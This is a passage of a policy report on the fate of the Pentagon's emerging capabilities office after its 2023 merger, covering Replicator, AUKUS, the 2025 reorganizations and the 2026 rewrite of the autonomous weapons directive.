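Horowitz hoped that more countries would join before a meeting planned for the first half of 2024. The total had reached 58 by November 27, 2024, a gain of seven in more than ten months. The Congressional Research Service still used that figure in March 2026. There seems to be no later public count and no announcement that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement.

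## Why was the office merged in 2023, and what became of its duties?

In January 2023, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 named the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office as the contact for senior reviews of autonomous weapons. That July, the Pentagon merged the office with the Force Development Office and put Michael Horowitz in charge of both, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*. The combined office was called Force Development and Emerging Capabilities. Horowitz, who had led the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, was promoted to deputy assistant secretary.

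### Why the two offices merged

The main reason for the merger, which Horowitz gave at CSIS in January 2024, was that his staff had realized much of their work was essentially about how the future military could use new technology safely and effectively. After the merger, they no longer had to persuade a separate Force Development Office before a technology could reach the Defense Planning Guidance or the budget.

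The Pentagon also wanted a separate office for strategy. That reason had little to do with technology, and the separation didn't last, because the next administration combined strategy with force development.

Horowitz's explanation is more convincing because it addresses his old office's main weakness. The Pentagon's decision to give both jobs to the technology office's director also supports it. If the Pentagon had only wanted to get rid of a small office, it could have put a budget planner in charge and made emerging capabilities a branch.

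### What the merged office did

The merger gave Horowitz's staff a direct role in writing the planning guidance and in budget debates. The office also assessed whether the forces in the budget could carry out the defense strategy, and looked for ways to fix any shortfalls.

Suppose such an assessment found that the Navy would run short of long-range missiles early in a war with China. A staff member who knew about robotic boats could suggest them as a partial substitute, a colleague could include them in the guidance, and the office could defend their funding in the budget review. Before July 2023, this would have required two offices with separate heads.

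The merged office also had what Horowitz called a third wing, for AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar I of the pact is meant to help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers cooperation on advanced technology, including AI. In 2024, Aiyer, the office's principal director, listed managing both pillars among its duties.

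Pillar II suited Horowitz's staff. All three AUKUS countries fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that drops floating sensors to listen for submarines. Horowitz told the CSIS audience that their teams were working on an algorithm to let each country's aircraft use data from the others' sensors. The countries had also demonstrated a drone swarm together in England in April 2023 and were planning joint exercises with uncrewed boats and submarines.

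Pillar I was a much stranger fit for the office, because nuclear-powered submarines are decades old and selling them to Australia depends mostly on shipyards, money and diplomacy. Pillar I gave the office a project that presidents and prime ministers cared about, but it must also have taken up a good deal of Horowitz's time.

### Replicator

The best public example of how the merged office worked is Replicator, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks's initiative to get new weapons to troops quickly and in large numbers. Its first project was "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning drones and other uncrewed craft cheap enough to lose in combat. In January 2024 Horowitz said the goal was to field several thousand within 18 to 24 months. He argued that militaries used to choose between precise weapons and plentiful ones, but now needed "precise mass", a combination of the two.

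Horowitz explained that OSD Policy had two jobs in the initiative. The first was to check that the chosen systems suited the National Defense Strategy's focus on China. For instance, a cheap drone with a ten-mile range might be excellent in Ukraine but nearly useless across the distances of the western Pacific. The second was to use its position in planning and budgeting to help identify which capabilities the military needed most.

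The Defense Innovation Unit led Replicator, with advice from Horowitz's staff. Gregory Allen, the event's host, asked Horowitz whether the next planning guidance would reflect the initiative. Horowitz replied that the guidance was classified, and said only that the department would keep investing in such systems. The office's general role is clear, but no public account identifies a drone that it added to the program or kept out.

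### Did emerging technology move to the center?

Horowitz told the same audience that emerging capabilities were no longer "a niche area" and that the merger had brought them into the center of planning for the future military.

The merged office's web page gives little support for this. The Department of Defense lists four missions there, all of them force development: preparing the planning guidance, representing the Under Secretary in the budget cycle, assessing risks to the planned force, and advising on the formal process for setting weapons requirements and buying weapons. The page mentions emerging capabilities only in the office's title and doesn't mention AI.

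The balance is different in Aiyer's slides, where four of the eight missions concern emerging capabilities, three concern force development, and one is AUKUS. The priorities for 2024 included AI, autonomy, threats from biotechnology, and removing obstacles to fielding directed-energy weapons.

Aiyer helped run the office, so the slides are a better guide to its work than the web page. They repeat three of the page's four missions almost word for word, which suggests that both drew on an older description of the Force Development Office. Most likely someone changed the title on the web page and never added the new duties. The omission isn't evidence that the staff had stopped working on AI.

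Even so, the slides describe only assignments, not results. The merger probably brought technology specialists closer to the budget, but outsiders can't tell whether funding increased without seeing the classified guidance. The merger also left emerging technology without its own office. That may not have mattered much under Horowitz, who had spent his career on the subject, but a successor with other interests could neglect it without having to close an office.

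### After Horowitz

Horowitz left in August 2024 to return to the University of Pennsylvania. DefenseScoop reported that a Pentagon spokesperson could not immediately confirm whether the department had chosen a permanent or acting successor. There seems to have been no permanent successor with the same title. By October 2025, Jason Hamm was the acting head, according to the Department of War's *Meet the Team*, a list of OSD Policy's offices and leaders.

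The Trump administration had meanwhile brought in Austin Dahmer, a former Marine officer and national security adviser to Senator Josh Hawley. *Austin Dahmer*, an official Department of War biography, lists his appointment as deputy assistant secretary for "Strategy and Force Development" on January 20, 2025. He soon took on more senior duties, including those of the assistant secretary and then of the deputy to Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy.

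### The October 2025 reorganization

A memorandum effective October 8, 2025, reorganized part of Colby's staff. The Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, and Capabilities, to whom the emerging capabilities office had once reported, became the Assistant Secretary for Strategy, Plans, and Forces. President Trump had nominated Dahmer for the job.

The Senate Armed Services Committee learned of the new title two days before Dahmer's confirmation hearing on November 4, more than three weeks after the change took effect. The department told the committee that the change was "cosmetic" and that the duties were the same. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this in the committee's *Confirmation Hearing on the Nominations* (2025). He said the department was changing the portfolios of three deputy assistant secretaries and moving AUKUS from Force Development and Emerging Capabilities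 to a different assistant secretary. If so, the change was more than cosmetic, since the merged office lost one of its three parts.

Lawmakers from both parties rebuked the Pentagon for not telling Congress about the new responsibilities, according to Bertuca and Maher's *Pentagon's new senior policy leadership shake-up rattles Congress* (2025). Republican Senator Dan Sullivan called Colby's office "the worst in the administration" to reach, and fellow Republican Tom Cotton complained of a "Pigpen-like mess," according to Defense One's *Pentagon's policy shop is a 'Pigpen-like mess'* (2025). Dahmer took responsibility for the late notice.

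Most of the anger was about other things, such as a pause in aid to Ukraine and the withdrawal of a brigade from Romania. Reed asked what had happened to AUKUS, but none of the complaints Defense One reported were about AI or autonomous weapons.

### When the name disappeared

The sources conflict over when "emerging capabilities" left the list of offices. Dahmer's biography suggests January 2025. It was written after September 2025, when the department adopted "Department of War" as a second name, so it could have used a later title for an earlier period. But it has "of Defense" in Dahmer's first title and "of War" in the later ones, so it seems to give each title as it was at the time.

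However, an October 29, 2025, copy of the staff list still shows two separate offices, with Hamm as acting head of Force Development and Emerging Capabilities and Christopher Bassler performing the duties of the deputy for Strategy. The list also uses the assistant secretary's old title three weeks after the memorandum, so it was out of date in at least one respect. The partial federal government shutdown that month may be why nobody had corrected it.

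Dahmer's written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Austin Dahmer*, prepared for the November hearing, describe a single deputy for Strategy and Force Development who "generates Department-wide strategy" and guides investments. By July 2026, the policy staff's website had a page for that deputy's office, with Bassler performing the deputy's duties. The 2026 list of offices no longer included emerging capabilities.

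The new administration most likely gave Dahmer a combined title in January 2025, left the two offices running separately, and formally joined them in the October 8 reorganization. This is an inference, because the full memorandum doesn't appear to be public. The website first showed the change at some point between October 29, 2025 and July 2026. Bassler came from the Strategy office, so strategy seems to have absorbed force development, undoing the separation the Pentagon had wanted in 2023.

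### Who does the work now?

Some of the office's old duties are easy to trace. The planning guidance remains with the assistant secretary, and Dahmer promised to finish it as early as possible each year so that the services could use it in their budgets. Another assistant secretary is responsible for AUKUS, though Reed didn't name the post.

The duties covering AI, autonomy, hypersonics, directed energy and biotechnology are harder to trace. The new office's web page, the Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development*, mentions technology only as an outside trend, alongside demographic and climate change. The office's missions include planning scenarios for future wars and talks with foreign strategy staffs, but not policy on any particular technology.

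This page isn't very reliable either. It leaves out the Defense Planning Guidance, which is central to force development, and its reference to climate change reads like text from an earlier administration. Someone may have kept the old Strategy office's description and changed the title, as seems to have happened with the merged office's page in 2023. The staff who worked on AI policy may still be there under another name.

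Interest in cheap, numerous weapons continued. Dahmer told the committee that he wanted to move the department away from "expensive, exquisite platforms" that it couldn't afford to lose, and Horowitz had made much the same case for Replicator. For Dahmer, though, new technology was one part of planning the force, and no official's title included it any longer.

Other parts of the Pentagon have gained influence. In 2026 the department put its technology offices under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also its chief technology officer. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, with a direct reporting line. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a November 30 memo set a target for it to begin operating by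 October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

These posts may well speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons, which was half the job of Horowitz's office. They are less suited to the other half, because a manager whose job is to deliver drones has little reason to ask whether the drones would make a war with China more likely, or to spend months persuading allies to accept common rules.

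### Memorandum 11 and the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security. It gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. It doesn't specify which parts of the directive should change or which official should draft the new text. The order also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, so that people can monitor them and correct what they do. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed AI adoption.

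A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a list of questions. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He warned that an accident could also lead a host country to restrict US use of its bases or airspace, and that an enemy might cause one by tampering with a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

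DefenseScoop reported that Gallego sent copies of the letter to Michael and to Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In 2022, a senator with such questions would probably have wanted Horowitz to answer them.

The Pentagon's public explanations had also become less accurate. Asked about the rewrite, a defense official said that, under the directive, a person "has always been in the loop," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 directive does not require this. Officers had made the same mistake in 2021, and Horowitz rewrote the directive partly to correct it. One statement to a reporter doesn't prove that the department has lost its expertise, but his office was supposed to catch this kind of error.

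The directive's wording had also become more important. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The meaning of "fully autonomous" matters a great deal in such a dispute. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July, argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

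Horowitz was fairly relaxed about the rewrite, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. But he wanted Congress to put the central role of humans in decisions about force into law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would partly do this by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks with AI and by making some of the directive's testing rules law. The bill doesn't define those levels, so the Pentagon would still have to decide what they mean.

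No new version of the directive appeared to be public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it, although the law would require it to tell the defense committees. It is therefore unknown which office a new version would name.

Under the 2023 text, the services must still mark requests for senior review for the attention of a director whose office no longer exists. The requirement still applies because the requests go to the Under Secretary and the reviewing officials' posts all still exist. But Colby's staff have to decide who handles the requests, and the public record doesn't show whom they have chosen.
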